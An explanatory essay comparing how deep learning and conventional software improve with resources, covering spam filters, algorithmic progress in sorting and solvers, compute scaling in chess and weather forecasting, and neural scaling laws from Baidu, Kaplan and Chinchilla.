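# How performance scales in deep learning and in ordinary software, and who can build capable AI systems

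## What does it mean to say that deep learning scales and ordinary software does not?

Deep learning is a way of making computer programs from examples. A programmer sets up a neural network, which is a long chain of simple arithmetic with adjustable numbers in it, and a training procedure uses examples of the task to set those numbers. Chatbots, speech recognisers and image generators are all made this way. Ordinary software, such as a payroll system, a web browser or the code that sorts a list of names, follows explicit instructions that people write.

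Deep learning is said to scale because people who train neural networks have found that a network usually does its job better when it gets more data and computation, and that they can predict roughly how much better. Ordinary software is said not to scale because it mostly improves when somebody thinks of a better method, which anyone can then copy and run. "Scale" here refers to how good the results are, but engineers also say that a website scales when it serves ten million visitors as well as it served ten thousand, and plenty of ordinary software scales in that sense.

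### A spam filter, built twice

Spam filtering is a useful example because Paul Graham did it both ways and described the results in *A Plan for Spam* (2002). Graham started with rules. A line of code can discard mail that begins "Dear Friend" or has a subject in all capitals. Looking for the word "click" alone caught 79.7% of the spam in Graham's collection and wrongly flagged 1.2% of the innocent mail. Graham spent about six months adding rules like these. The last few percent of spam were very hard to catch, and stricter rules flagged more innocent mail, which for most users is much worse than letting some spam through.

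Then Graham tried statistics. The new program took about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 good ones and cut them into tokens, the words or pieces of words in which people count text data. It counted how often each token turned up in each pile. Leaving out a few adjustments, a token that appears *b* times in *B* spam messages and *g* times in *G* good ones gets the spam probability

*p* = (*b*/*B*) / (*b*/*B* + *g*/*G*).

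For a new message, the program picks the fifteen tokens whose probabilities lie furthest from 0.5 and combines them:

*P* = *p*₁*p*₂…*p*₁₅ / (*p*₁*p*₂…*p*₁₅ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*₁₅)).

One of Graham's messages contained "madam" (spam probability 0.99) and "shortest" (0.047). Those two words alone would give the message a spam probability of 0.83. The other thirteen tokens raised it to 0.9027, just above the 0.9 at which the filter discards mail. On Graham's own mailbox, the filter missed fewer than 5 spam messages in 1,000 and flagged no innocent ones. It also used clues that Graham had never thought of, such as "ff0000", the web code for bright red, which was as strong a sign of spam as any pornographic word. This filter, based on counting tokens, did better than the rules Graham had spent six months writing by hand, but he gives no final error rate for those rules, so the size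 of the improvement is unknown.

Graham's filter learned from data, but it was not a neural network. It kept one number per token and ignored word order. A network for the same job turns the tokens into numbers, multiplies and adds them through several layers, and outputs the probability that the message is spam. The adjustable numbers in those layers are its parameters. They start out random, so the first outputs are useless. A training program shows the network a message, compares its output with the correct label, uses calculus to work out which way to nudge each parameter to shrink the error, and repeats this many times. Nobody has to write a rule that "special offers" is more suspicious than "approach offers", because the parameters can come to reflect this if the examples support it.

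The loss measures a network's error, so lower is better. A common choice is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right answer. If a message is spam and the network gave that a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.11; at 0.5 it is 0.69, and at 0.1 it is 2.3. Language models, the networks behind chatbots, use the same formula, and the right answer is the token that came next in the text. A network can get a low loss on its training examples by memorising them, so researchers judge it by its average loss on text it has not seen.

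All of this takes compute, the amount of calculation used, which is counted in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Suppose, for illustration, that the network has a million parameters and the 8,000 messages average 500 tokens each, or 4 million tokens in total. Running a simple network takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token, so classifying one message takes about a billion FLOP. Training takes around three times as much compute per token, because it must also work out how much to nudge each parameter, so one pass through the examples takes about 24 trillion FLOP. Running the finished network on new messages is called inference. One training pass takes as much compute as inference on 24,000 messages, but the total used for inference keeps growing as long as anyone uses the filter.

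Large mail services did eventually adopt learned filters, but they kept their rules too. In February 2019 Google announced that it had added filters built with TensorFlow, its machine-learning library, to Gmail's existing rules and older learned filters, and that the new filters were blocking around 100 million more spam messages a day. CircleID's *Gmail Is Blocking 100 Million More Spam Messages Every Day With AI* (2019) quotes a Google product manager who attributed the improvement to patterns in large data sets that people writing rules might miss. Gmail had 1.5 billion users, so the new filters blocked about one extra message per user every two weeks, in a system that was already very good.

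### Two meanings of performance

A program that sorts names into alphabetical order is either right or wrong, and once it is right, nobody can improve its answer. Improving its performance can then only mean getting the same answer sooner, or with less memory or electricity. These gains can be enormous. *True Stories of Algorithmic Improvement* describes a routine for counting pairs of words that needed about 90 trillion steps until a programmer rearranged its loops, after which it produced the same counts in about 10 million.

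The quality of a trained model's answers can vary. A spam filter can be right 95% or 99.9% of the time, and a translation can be clumsy or good. Speed still matters, but it can be traded against quality. In *Software 2.0* (2017), Andrej Karpathy, then head of artificial intelligence at Tesla, wrote that developers can remove half of a network's channels (the parallel units in each layer) and retrain it, and it will run twice as fast and work a bit worse. If they have more data or compute, they can add channels and retrain it to work better. Making a large hand-written program twice as fast is difficult, even at some cost to what it does, because there is no similarly simple adjustment.

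Confusing the two meanings leads to bad predictions about spending. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, reports in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) that when training gets cheaper, companies spend the saving on a better model. He objects to the view of AI as one thing of constant quality that keeps getting cheaper. That view would be right if AI were like sorting, and a method that halved the cost of training would then halve the bill.

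The distinction doesn't line up perfectly with the two kinds of software. A neural network can do a job where only speed and memory count. Karpathy cites one that replaced part of a database's index and was up to 70% faster than the conventional design. And many ordinary programs, including route planners, chess programs and Graham's rules, give answers that could be better. But Graham's rules lacked any dependable way of turning more effort into fewer mistakes.

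### Money and quality

In its strong form, the thesis is that money improves quality far more directly in deep learning than in ordinary software. Martin Casado, who invests in technology companies for the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, makes this case in *Bitter Economics* (2025). He argues that there is a hard limit to how fast a conventional software project can improve when its backers add cash and staff. Fred Brooks made a similar point decades ago in *The Mythical Man-Month*, which explains why adding programmers to a late project tends to make it later. Casado adds that too much funding usually harms a start-up, but that small AI teams can turn large sums into working systems by buying data and chips. He draws on his experience as an investor and offers no measurements. He also concedes that AI is often a very inefficient way to solve a problem and that much traditional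 software will stay.

Amodei illustrates the idea with hypothetical numbers. A model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40%, and a $100 million model 60%. Going from 20% to 40% takes an extra $9 million, and going from 40% to 60% takes an extra $90 million. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, describes the same relation in *Three Observations* (2025), where he writes that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. A logarithm rises by the same amount each time its input grows tenfold. The buyer therefore knows roughly what the next step will bring, but pays about ten times as much for it as for the last one.

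Altman adds that it seems possible to spend arbitrary amounts and keep getting predictable gains. No measurement could establish this, since researchers can only measure models that someone has already paid to train. Altman and Amodei both lead companies that raise very large sums for training, and Amodei was arguing for limits on chip exports to China, a policy that makes sense only if compute matters a great deal. Their claim may still be true, but the evidence for it has to come from measured scaling laws rather than from people who sell the models. Scaling laws are formulas that researchers fit to predict a model's loss from its parameters, data and compute.

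### What Karpathy and Sutton argued

Karpathy's essay is the best-known statement of the contrast between written and learned programs. In what he calls Software 1.0, a programmer specifies one particular program by writing each instruction. In Software 2.0, people specify a goal, such as agreeing with a set of labelled examples, and outline the structure of a network. Training then searches for parameters that meet the goal. On this view, the data set is the real source code, and training acts as the compiler, the tool that turns source code into something a machine can run. When the program fails on a rare case, its developers add more examples of that case instead of editing a line of code.

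Karpathy expected this approach to spread wherever people can check results repeatedly with few resources but cannot easily write down the method. Spam filtering fits that description well, unlike payroll. But *Software 2.0* is mostly about how programmers will work. It contains no scaling law and no estimate of the resources a given improvement requires; the remark about adding channels comes closest. Karpathy also warns that developers may have to choose between a 90% accurate model they understand and a 99% accurate one they don't.

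Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), argues in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that the same pattern has recurred over seventy years of AI research. Researchers build their own knowledge of a subject into a program, which is satisfying and helps at first. Progress then levels off, and a more general method that can use more computation eventually overtakes theirs. Sutton draws his examples from chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In chess, researchers who had tried to capture human understanding of the game were dismayed when a program relying on massive search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997.

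That chess program makes it harder to use Sutton's essay as evidence that ordinary software doesn't scale. People wrote its instructions and, as Sutton notes, learning played little part in it, yet it played better with more computation. Sutton argues that search and learning outperform hand-built knowledge within AI, and he doesn't compare them with software such as databases and sorting routines.

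Sutton's argument rests on the falling price of computation, which lets a researcher who waits buy far more of it for the same money. People who quote him in support of huge training budgets tend to confuse this with outspending a rival this year.

### The misreading

Many readers took away a blunter message, that scale is all you need and algorithms hardly matter. *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025) notes that if this were true, the only work left would be to gather more compute and data. *True Stories of Algorithmic Improvement* calls the picture of raw compute plus dumb algorithms largely a misinterpretation of Sutton, and his text mostly supports that. Search and learning are themselves algorithms, and someone has to invent good versions of them. Sutton also writes that using human knowledge need not conflict with using computation, although in practice the two compete for researchers'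 time. In the interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), Dwarkesh Patel offered the milder reading that hand-tuning works but scales much worse than compute, and Sutton agreed.

Still, the readers had some excuse, because the essay also states that leveraging computation is "the only thing that matters" in the long run. Someone who remembers only that line will remember the blunt version.

A more careful reading separates two sorts of cleverness. In CeSIA's *Scaling*, a textbook chapter from a French AI-safety centre, the warning applies to engineering that encodes facts about a particular subject, such as hand-made rules about grammar. It does not apply to general improvements that get more out of the same compute, and the chapter's example is the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. I

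t is not always easy to say which sort an idea belongs to. Sutton allows that modern vision networks keep the notion of convolution, which applies the same small pattern detector at every position in an image. That is a general method, but it also builds in a fact about pictures: a cat is a cat wherever it sits in the frame.

Anna Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, asks whose knowledge the lesson is supposed to exclude. A Go program can produce new data by playing itself for as long as the computer runs, but a language model learns from text that people wrote, so scaling it up adds more human knowledge. Sutton also sees this difficulty. He told Patel that large language models may be the next method based on human knowledge to be overtaken, this time by systems that learn from their own experience. He also described the bitter lesson as an observation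 about seventy years of history that need not hold for the next seventy.

Neither essay settles how far the contrast between deep learning and ordinary software holds. Some hand-written programs do better with more computation, and deep learning has its own clever methods, many of them free to copy. The contrast also affects who can build good systems. Graham could build a good spam filter alone, with 8,000 emails. If a model's quality depends mainly on what its makers can spend, whoever has the most money and chips has the advantage. A small developer has a much better chance if quality depends mainly on published ideas.

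## What makes ordinary software better?

Ordinary software mostly gets better when somebody finds a method that needs fewer steps. Sorting is the textbook example. Suppose a program has to put a million names in alphabetical order. The obvious method is to search the whole list for the name that comes first, move it to the top, search the rest for the next one, and so on. The first pass covers a million names and the second covers 999,999. For *n* names the total is (*n*² + *n*)/2 steps, or about half a trillion here.

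Merge sort gets the same result by repeatedly halving the list until each piece holds a single name, then joining the pieces in pairs. Joining two sorted pieces is quick because the next name is always at the front of one of them. Each round of joining handles every name once, and twenty rounds are enough because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. The total is about 20 million steps.

Computer scientists compare methods by how fast the number of steps grows with the size of the input, which they call asymptotic complexity. They ignore constant multipliers, such as the half in the formula above. A method takes O(*n*²) steps if, once *n* is large enough, the count stays below *n*² times some fixed number. The obvious way of sorting is O(*n*²), or quadratic, and merge sort is O(*n* log *n*), where the logarithm counts the halvings. With the constants dropped, a computer that performs a billion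 steps per second would need these times:

| Names to sort | Quadratic method | *n* log *n* method | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 10⁶ steps, 0.001 seconds | 10⁴ steps, 0.00001 seconds | 100 |
| 1 million | 10¹² steps, 17 minutes | 2 × 10⁷ steps, 0.02 seconds | 50,000 |
| 1 billion | 10¹⁸ steps, 32 years | 3 × 10¹⁰ steps, 30 seconds | 33 million |

If computers doubled in speed every two years, hardware alone would take about 31 years to make a program 50,000 times faster. Anyone can get the same speedup immediately and for free by copying a few dozen lines of code for merge sort.

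Almost no further gain of this kind is possible. There are *n*! possible orders for *n* names (*n* × (*n* − 1) × … × 1), and comparing two names is guaranteed to rule out at most half of the orders that are still possible. Any method that works by comparing names therefore needs at least log₂(*n*!) comparisons in the worst case, or about 18.5 million for a million names. Merge sort is already close to that limit, so a company that spent a billion dollars on a better comparison method could reduce the number of comparisons only slightly.

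### How often such gains turn up

Sorting could be an exception. In 2010 the US president's science advisers wrote that in many areas, gains from better algorithms had vastly exceeded those from faster processors, but their evidence came from a single kind of program. In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, Sherry and Thompson (2021) checked the claim across many more kinds of algorithms. They reviewed 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers and grouped the algorithms into 113 families, each of which solves one problem exactly. They counted a new algorithm as an improvement only if it lowered the worst-case growth rate. Then they compared each family's average yearly gain with the yearly gain of computer chips on a standard speed test.

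About half of the families had barely improved, while 14% had improved by more than 1,000% a year on average. In these fast-improving families, somebody had usually replaced an exponential method with a polynomial one. With an exponential method, adding one item to the input can double the work, so an input of 100 items can need 2¹⁰⁰ steps. A computer that runs a billion steps per second would take about 40 trillion years to finish. With a polynomial method that takes *n*³ steps for *n* items, the same computer would process the same input in a thousandth of a second.

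The share of families that improved faster than hardware was 18% for problems of size one thousand, 30% for one million and 43% for one billion. The median family's yearly improvement also rose with problem size, from 6% to 15% to 28%. The sorting table shows the same effect, because a lower growth rate saves more steps on a larger input.

The gains behind these yearly averages came in occasional jumps. Chips got faster fairly smoothly for decades, whereas the average algorithm family in the survey had only 1.44 improvements after its first algorithm. One family, for example, arranges records in a tree so that a program can look them up as quickly as possible. The simplest method takes exponential time. In 1971 Donald Knuth reduced this to *n*³, and Hu and Tucker reduced it to *n* log *n* the same year. Fifty years later, that was still the best growth rate anyone had found for an exact answer.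 A manager could not have budgeted for another improvement, because there may not have been one to find.

The survey compares growth rates, which ignore constant factors, so a method with a better growth rate could still be slower in practice if its constant is large. The fastest known methods for multiplying very large matrices have this problem, and nobody uses them. Sherry and Thompson therefore reconstructed the actual step counts for 65% of the families and found almost the same gains.

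Progress of this kind has slowed. Researchers improved 34% of the known families during the 1970s, and the rate fell in later decades. Many families, such as comparison sorting, have reached their limit. *How fast are algorithms reducing the demands on memory?* (Rome, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work which found that 64% of the surveyed algorithms already had the best possible growth rate. A later paper from the same group found that this was true for around half of the problems. Rome and colleagues also found that nearly 80% of the families had made no progress in reducing memory use since their first algorithm.

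### Twenty years of better solvers

Software can improve a lot in practice without its worst-case growth rate improving, because real problems are rarely the worst case. In a SAT problem, for example, the task is to assign true or false to each statement in a long logical formula so that the whole formula is true, or to prove that this is impossible. Engineers use SAT to check chip designs, among other things. Nobody knows a method that is fast on every formula, but programs called solvers have become very good at the formulas people care about.

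Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, tested how much of this came from better solvers and how much from better computers. They collected old machines from friends and colleagues, and settled on one from 1999 and one from 2019. On each they ran three old solvers and three new ones, with 15 minutes for each of 200 problems. The average numbers of problems solved were:

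| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Solvers from 1996–2003 | 53 | 80 |
| Solvers from 2016–2019 | 94 | 191 |

New software on the old computer and old software on the new computer seem about even. The first combination did slightly better, but the two tie at 124 problems if a problem counts as solved when any of the three solvers managed it. The researchers chose problems that weren't hopeless for the old solvers, which helps the old software, but they also limited every run to 512 megabytes of memory, which takes away part of the modern computer's advantage.

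Better software alone raised the number of problems solved by 41 and better hardware alone raised it by 27, but the two together raised it by 138. This may be partly because people write software for the machines they have. The winner of the 2019 SAT Race solved 195 problems on the new computer, more than any other solver, but only 77 on the old one. The researchers suspect that its makers had tuned it heavily for modern hardware.

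The president's advisers had based their claim on solvers for linear programming, which means choosing quantities to minimise a cost within a set of limits, where the cost and limits are all weighted sums of those quantities. An oil refinery might use it to decide how much of each crude to buy. Mixed-integer programming also requires some quantities to be whole numbers, such as the number of lorries to send, and this makes the problem much harder. *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) compared the best solvers from around 2001 with the best from 2020 on the same computer. The new ones were about 9 times faster on linear programs and 50 times faster on mixed-integer ones. Hardware had become about 20 times faster over the same period, so the combined speedups were about 180 times for linear programs and 1,000 times for mixed-integer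 ones.

Those averages only cover problems that the old solvers could finish. A standard set of 240 mixed-integer problems included 149 that no old solver could finish within a day, even on a modern computer. The new solvers typically needed less than two minutes for each.

Other estimates are much larger. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015) cites an estimate that better software alone made mixed-integer solvers 780,000 times faster between 1991 and 2015, against about 570,000 times from hardware between 1993 and 2015. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) reports a similar gain, with speed doubling every 13 months for 21 years, but warns that the head of Gurobi, which sells these solvers, designed the test and had a reason to show large gains. Koch and colleagues show that, on one set of problems, changing only the time limit and the penalty for unsolved problems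 could produce a speed-up of anything from 37 to more than 8,000 times. Their figure of 50, together with the list of newly solvable problems, is more trustworthy than any single huge number.

Solver progress also came about differently from Knuth's. Developers added hundreds of tricks that simplify a problem before the search starts, spot symmetries in it or rule out whole regions of possible answers, and many of them make the others work better. Koch and colleagues report that each new idea now helps a smaller share of problems. For linear programming, almost no new ideas were appearing by the middle of the period, and Gurobi reported in its 2017 slides that the algorithms had progressed little since 2004.

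Extra computing time helped these programs surprisingly little. In the tests by Koch and colleagues, only 14 problems took the old solvers more than two hours but less than a day. The old solvers usually finished a problem fairly soon or not at all, so giving them twelve times as much computing time would have solved only a few more problems. This is the best evidence in this field for the claim that ordinary software does not scale. Hardware may matter more in future. None of the leading solvers used graphics chips in 2020, but *cuPDLPx* (2025) describes a linear-programming solver built for them.

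### Programs that do get better with more compute

Other hand-written programs, like the one that beat Kasparov, do give better answers when they have more computation.

Some programs can give more accurate answers if they run for longer. Suppose a program has to find where a curve crosses zero, somewhere between 0 and 1. It checks the midpoint, keeps the half that contains the crossing, and repeats. Each step halves the possible error, so ten more steps make the answer about a thousand times more accurate. Accuracy improves far faster with extra computation here than anywhere in deep learning, but few problems allow this. Li, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress*, surveyed 118 important problems and found that accepting a slightly wrong answer had made only about 20% of them substantially faster to solve. For those problems, the speedup can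 be very large. Finding the shortest round trip through one set of 85,900 stops took 136 years of processor time, while an approximate method can handle 100,000 stops in minutes and guarantees a route no more than 1.5 times as long as the shortest one.

Chess, Go and weather forecasting are closer to deep learning, because each further improvement takes many times more computing than the last. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, collected decades of records on how well such programs performed and how much computing they used. In chess, a tenfold increase in computing came with a gain of 242 points on the Elo rating scale. A player rated 242 points above an opponent can expect to score about 80% against them. In Go, the gain was 246 points. In US weather forecasting, the error in temperature predictions three days ahead fell by a third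 of a degree Fahrenheit with each tenfold increase in computing. That error was 5.8 degrees in 1972 and 3.0 in 2017.

A chess program looks ahead at its own possible moves, the replies to each, the replies to those, and so on. If there are *b* possible moves at each turn, looking *d* turns ahead means examining *b*ᵈ positions. With ten moves per turn, four turns ahead means 10,000 positions and six turns means a million. So a program that can examine *C* positions can look log *C* / log *b* turns ahead, and every tenfold increase in computing extends the search by the same small amount. Looking ahead is harder in Go because there are more possible moves per turn. After one move by each player, there are 400 possible positions in chess and about 130,000 in Go.

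Weather models face a similar limit. They divide the atmosphere into boxes and calculate how air, heat and moisture pass between them. Smaller boxes give a more accurate picture, but halving the length of every side means eight times as many boxes. Ten times the computing therefore shrinks the sides only by a factor of about 2.2. The boxes in the leading European model shrank from 210 kilometres wide in 1979 to 9 kilometres in 2016. Because small measurement errors grow, forecasters also have to run the model many times from slightly different starting conditions, which can multiply the computing by another 50 to 100.

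These programs follow the pattern that Altman described for AI models, with roughly equal gains for each tenfold increase in resources. So the kind of task matters at least as much as whether a person or a training procedure produced the program. More computing can't improve a list that is already sorted, but it can always let a chess program look further ahead. The chess program needs that extra computing at every move, whereas much of a neural network's computing is done once, during training.

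Thompson and colleagues also report that computing power explains between 49% and 94% of the improvement in the fields they studied, meaning that a straight line fitted to the data accounts for that share of the variation in performance. Computers and algorithms improved over the same decades, so that share includes some of the improvement that came from better algorithms. The chess figure is 88%, yet the same paper cites an experiment which found that a modern chess program would have played at Kasparov's level on a single ordinary PC from 1994. IBM's Deep Blue needed a supercomputer to do that a few years later, so much of the progress since then must have come from better software.

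The estimates of how much a tenfold increase in computing power improves performance are better supported. Before they built the machine, Deep Blue's designers expected ten times the speed to add about 200 rating points. US weather forecasters run a model for longer than they could in normal service and check whether the forecast improves before they ask for a bigger computer. The evidence for the paper's figures on oil exploration and protein folding is much weaker. The oil result is based on one company, BP, after problems with the data for three others, and the protein result is based on only five systems.

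Several of these fields have since moved to learned models. The Go and protein records already include some. AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, used neural networks, and two of the five protein systems were versions of DeepMind's AlphaFold. Version 16.1 of the free chess program Stockfish, released in 2024, removed the last hand-written rules for judging a position, and the program now uses two neural networks for this. People still write the code that searches through the moves. Weather services have started to run learned models alongside their simulations. The chess and weather estimates mostly describe the older kind of program, since the chess record ends in 2019 and the weather record in 2017.

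### What it costs, and who can do it

For most of the history of software, making a better program has mainly required the time of people who could write it. Inventing merge sort, for example, didn't take much computing power. A rich company can hire more programmers, but Brooks's law (adding people to a late software project makes it later) suggests that this is a poor way to turn money into software, as Casado also argued.

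*Big Data = Big Insights?* (Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues, 2022) measured how much code teams changed in 201 open-source projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, with teams of between 2 and 1,711 people. Doubling a team's size was associated with a drop of 22% to 30% in the average member's output, so the doubled team produced about 1.4 to 1.6 times as much as before. If that rate held, a team ten times as large would produce only three or four times as much.

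That is a gain, so extra people can help. Schweik, English and colleagues, in *Brooks’ versus Linus’ Law*, found that open-source projects with more programmers were more likely to succeed. The two results are compatible, because a project can benefit from an extra programmer even if everyone's average output falls. Promising projects probably also attract more programmers, which would produce the same correlation. The amount of code people change is also a crude measure of what they achieve, since a programmer who finds an *n* log *n* method may change only forty lines.

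Gote and colleagues also found that team size alone accounted for less than 15% of the differences in productivity. Among small teams, output per person varied by a factor of around ten thousand. Some of that variation must be the difference between someone who fixes a typo and someone who works on the project full time, but even so, who is on the team seems to matter far more than how many people are on it.

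Companies can limit free copying by keeping their code secret, as the makers of commercial solvers do. Koch and colleagues couldn't establish exactly which improvements each company had added. But secrecy protects a lead only until somebody else has similar ideas or the people who had the original ideas leave.

One good example is CPLEX, a well-known solver that belongs to IBM. Three people who had worked on it started a rival company, Gurobi, in 2008, according to one founder's account on Gurobi's website. About two years later, the three main commercial solvers, CPLEX, Gurobi and Xpress, had about the same average speed on a new set of test problems put together by researchers. Gurobi's founders had already helped to make CPLEX more than ten times faster in a single release, and they didn't need IBM's money to use their expertise. *An overview of mathematical programming solvers* describes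 a similar case in China, where several new solvers, including COPT, which Cardinal Operations launched in 2019, appeared within a few years. Some of them are now among the best performers in independent tests.

The chess computer Deep Blue had 480 specialised processors and could examine 200 million positions per second. Stockfish is a free chess program that volunteers build without a company. By July 2021 it was the best in the world, with a rating 665 points above the highest any human has reached, although computers and people earn their ratings against different opponents. Testing each proposed change takes a lot of computing, and supporters lend their own machines for it.

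## How does a neural network's performance depend on data, size and compute?

A neural network's error falls along a smooth curve as its training data, parameters or compute increase. Researchers can measure this curve on small networks and extend it to larger ones. Chess programs improved with similar regularity, gaining about the same number of rating points each time their computing power grew tenfold.

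The curve is usually close to a power law, in which the error is proportional to the input raised to a fixed negative power. If the power is −0.3, each doubling of the data multiplies the error by 2^(−0.3), or about 0.81. The 0.3 is the scaling exponent, and a larger exponent means faster improvement.

### Learning curves at Baidu

Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) at the Chinese search company Baidu made the first broad set of measurements, reported in *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically*. They trained some of the best networks of the time for translation, text prediction, image recognition and speech recognition on larger and larger portions of the data, starting in most cases with about 0.1% and roughly doubling each time. For each portion, they looked for the network size that did best on examples kept out of training. The experiments used about 50 years of graphics-chip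 time.

The exponents differed greatly between tasks. The last two columns below follow from the exponents by arithmetic:

| Task | Scaling exponent | Error removed by doubling the data | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the object in a photo | 0.309 | 19% | 9 times as much |
| Transcribing speech | 0.299 | 19% | 10 times |
| Translating German into English | 0.128 | 8% | 220 times |
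| Predicting the next character of a text | 0.094 | 6% | 1,600 times |
| Predicting the next word of a text | 0.066 | 4% | about 40,000 times |

A company that wanted to halve its speech recogniser's mistakes could plan to collect ten times as many recordings. Halving the loss on next-word prediction, the task used to train today's chatbots, would have taken 40,000 times the data. That was out of reach, and the trend might well have ended long before that point.

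Changing the network's design moved the curve up or down but did not make it steeper. Two very different designs for predicting words had almost the same exponent. For predicting characters, a different training procedure lowered the error by about 5% at every data set size but did not change the slope. Hestness and colleagues found nothing that changed the exponent for a given task, but they tried only a few designs, and none was a transformer.

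The power law held only in the middle of each curve. With fewer than about 25 photos of each kind of object, the image networks did no better than guessing. With much more data, a network of fixed size ran out of capacity, and further data helped only if the network grew too. A speech network with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving at around 170 hours of recordings, and one with 6 million stopped at around 860 hours.

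### OpenAI measures size and compute

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, did the same for transformers and added the other two inputs. Most of the team, which included Dario Amodei, worked at OpenAI. They trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. When nothing else limited a model, its loss fell as a power of each input, with exponents of 0.076 for parameters, 0.095 for data and 0.050 for compute. Ten times the compute therefore lowered the loss by about 11%, and this held across a hundred-million-fold range of compute.

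The shape of the network hardly mattered. A wide model with 6 layers came within 3% of the loss of a narrow one with 48. This was a strong argument for spending money on a bigger network rather than on a year of redesigning one.

A developer with a fixed budget still has to divide it between size and data. As with the spam filter, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. For *N* parameters and *D* tokens the training compute is therefore

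*C* ≈ 6*ND*.

Doubling a model's parameters increases training compute as much as doubling its training data. Kaplan and colleagues found that large models learn more from each token than small ones do, and concluded that developers should train very large models but stop early. They estimated that developers with ten times the compute should make the model more than five times larger and use almost twice as much data.

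Developers followed this advice. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and both were trained on 300 billion tokens. Megatron-Turing, from Microsoft and Nvidia, had 530 billion parameters and was trained on slightly fewer tokens.

### Chinchilla

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) showed that this advice was wrong and that parameters and data should grow at about the same rate. The team at DeepMind trained more than 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. In one experiment they fixed nine compute budgets and trained models of many sizes on each, so larger models got fewer tokens. For each budget, loss was lowest at an intermediate size. This best size grew in proportion to *C*^0.49, where *C* is compute, and the best amount of data grew in proportion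 to *C*^0.51. Two other methods gave exponents for size of 0.50 and 0.46. A hundred times the compute should therefore go into a model about ten times larger, trained on about ten times as much text.

They also fitted a formula to all the results:

*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β.

The first term, *E*, is the irreducible loss, which no amount of training removes because text is partly unpredictable. For example, no reader can be sure which name a novelist will give the next character. The second term is the loss from having too few parameters to represent all the patterns in language. The third is the loss from training on too little text. The fitted values were *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, α = 0.34, *B* = 410.7 and β = 0.28.

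To test the result, the team trained a model called Chinchilla with about the same compute as Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. Putting both models into the formula shows what was wrong with Gopher:

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Irreducible loss | 1.69 | 1.69 |
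| Loss from too few parameters | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Loss from too little data | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Predicted loss (terms rounded separately) | 1.97 | 1.92 |

Adding any number of parameters to Gopher would have lowered its loss by at most 0.05. Training it on more text could have lowered the loss much further. Small models are instead limited by their size. By the same formula, a model with a billion parameters can never get below a loss of about 2.05, even with unlimited data.

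Compute is best split between model size and data when the same small percentage increase in either would help equally. Making the model 1% larger reduces the second term by about α%, and adding 1% more data reduces the third by about β%, for the same extra compute. The split is therefore best when α*A*/*N*^α equals β*B*/*D*^β. Because α and β are similar, the two terms stay about the same size, and *N* and *D* should both grow roughly as the square root of compute.

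Chinchilla beat Gopher on almost every test, and its ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb. However, that ratio minimises only the compute used in training. A smaller model takes less compute to run, so developers often choose one and train it for longer. The formula implies that a model half the ideal size can reach the same loss with about 2.4 times the data. Training it takes about 20% more compute, but each later use takes half as much.

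### Why the two studies disagreed

Kaplan and colleagues left embeddings out of their parameter counts because the results looked tidier without them. An embedding is the list of numbers a language model stores for each token in its vocabulary. Embeddings are a negligible share of the parameters in a model the size of GPT-3, but they can be more than half of the total in a model with fewer than about 10 million other parameters. Many of the models in the 2020 study were small.

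Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, worked out how much this mattered. They used the Chinchilla formula to generate artificial results for models as small as Kaplan's, then left out the embedding parameters. This gave an exponent for model size of 0.74 to 0.78, close to Kaplan's 0.73, although the formula itself has an exponent of about 0.5. They also trained five very small networks and got 0.49 when they counted every parameter and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

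Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) studied the same question in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, using more than 900 training runs. They first copied the 2020 set-up and got an exponent of about 0.85, near the 0.88 that Kaplan's team had found before making a correction. Counting the compute used by the network's last layer lowered it to 0.70. The smallest models had spent most of their training in the warm-up, an opening phase in which the training program makes deliberately small adjustments. Shortening this phase lowered the exponent to 0.60, and then tuning the training settings separately for each model size lowered it to about 0.50.

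Hoffmann's team had offered a different explanation, that Kaplan's team had not matched the rate at which adjustments shrink during training to the length of each run. Porian and colleagues found that this made little difference. Like Pearce and Song, they found that the largest single cause was how Kaplan's team had counted parameters and compute. Partly because of how Kaplan's team had handled its smallest models, companies trained their largest models on too little text for about two years.

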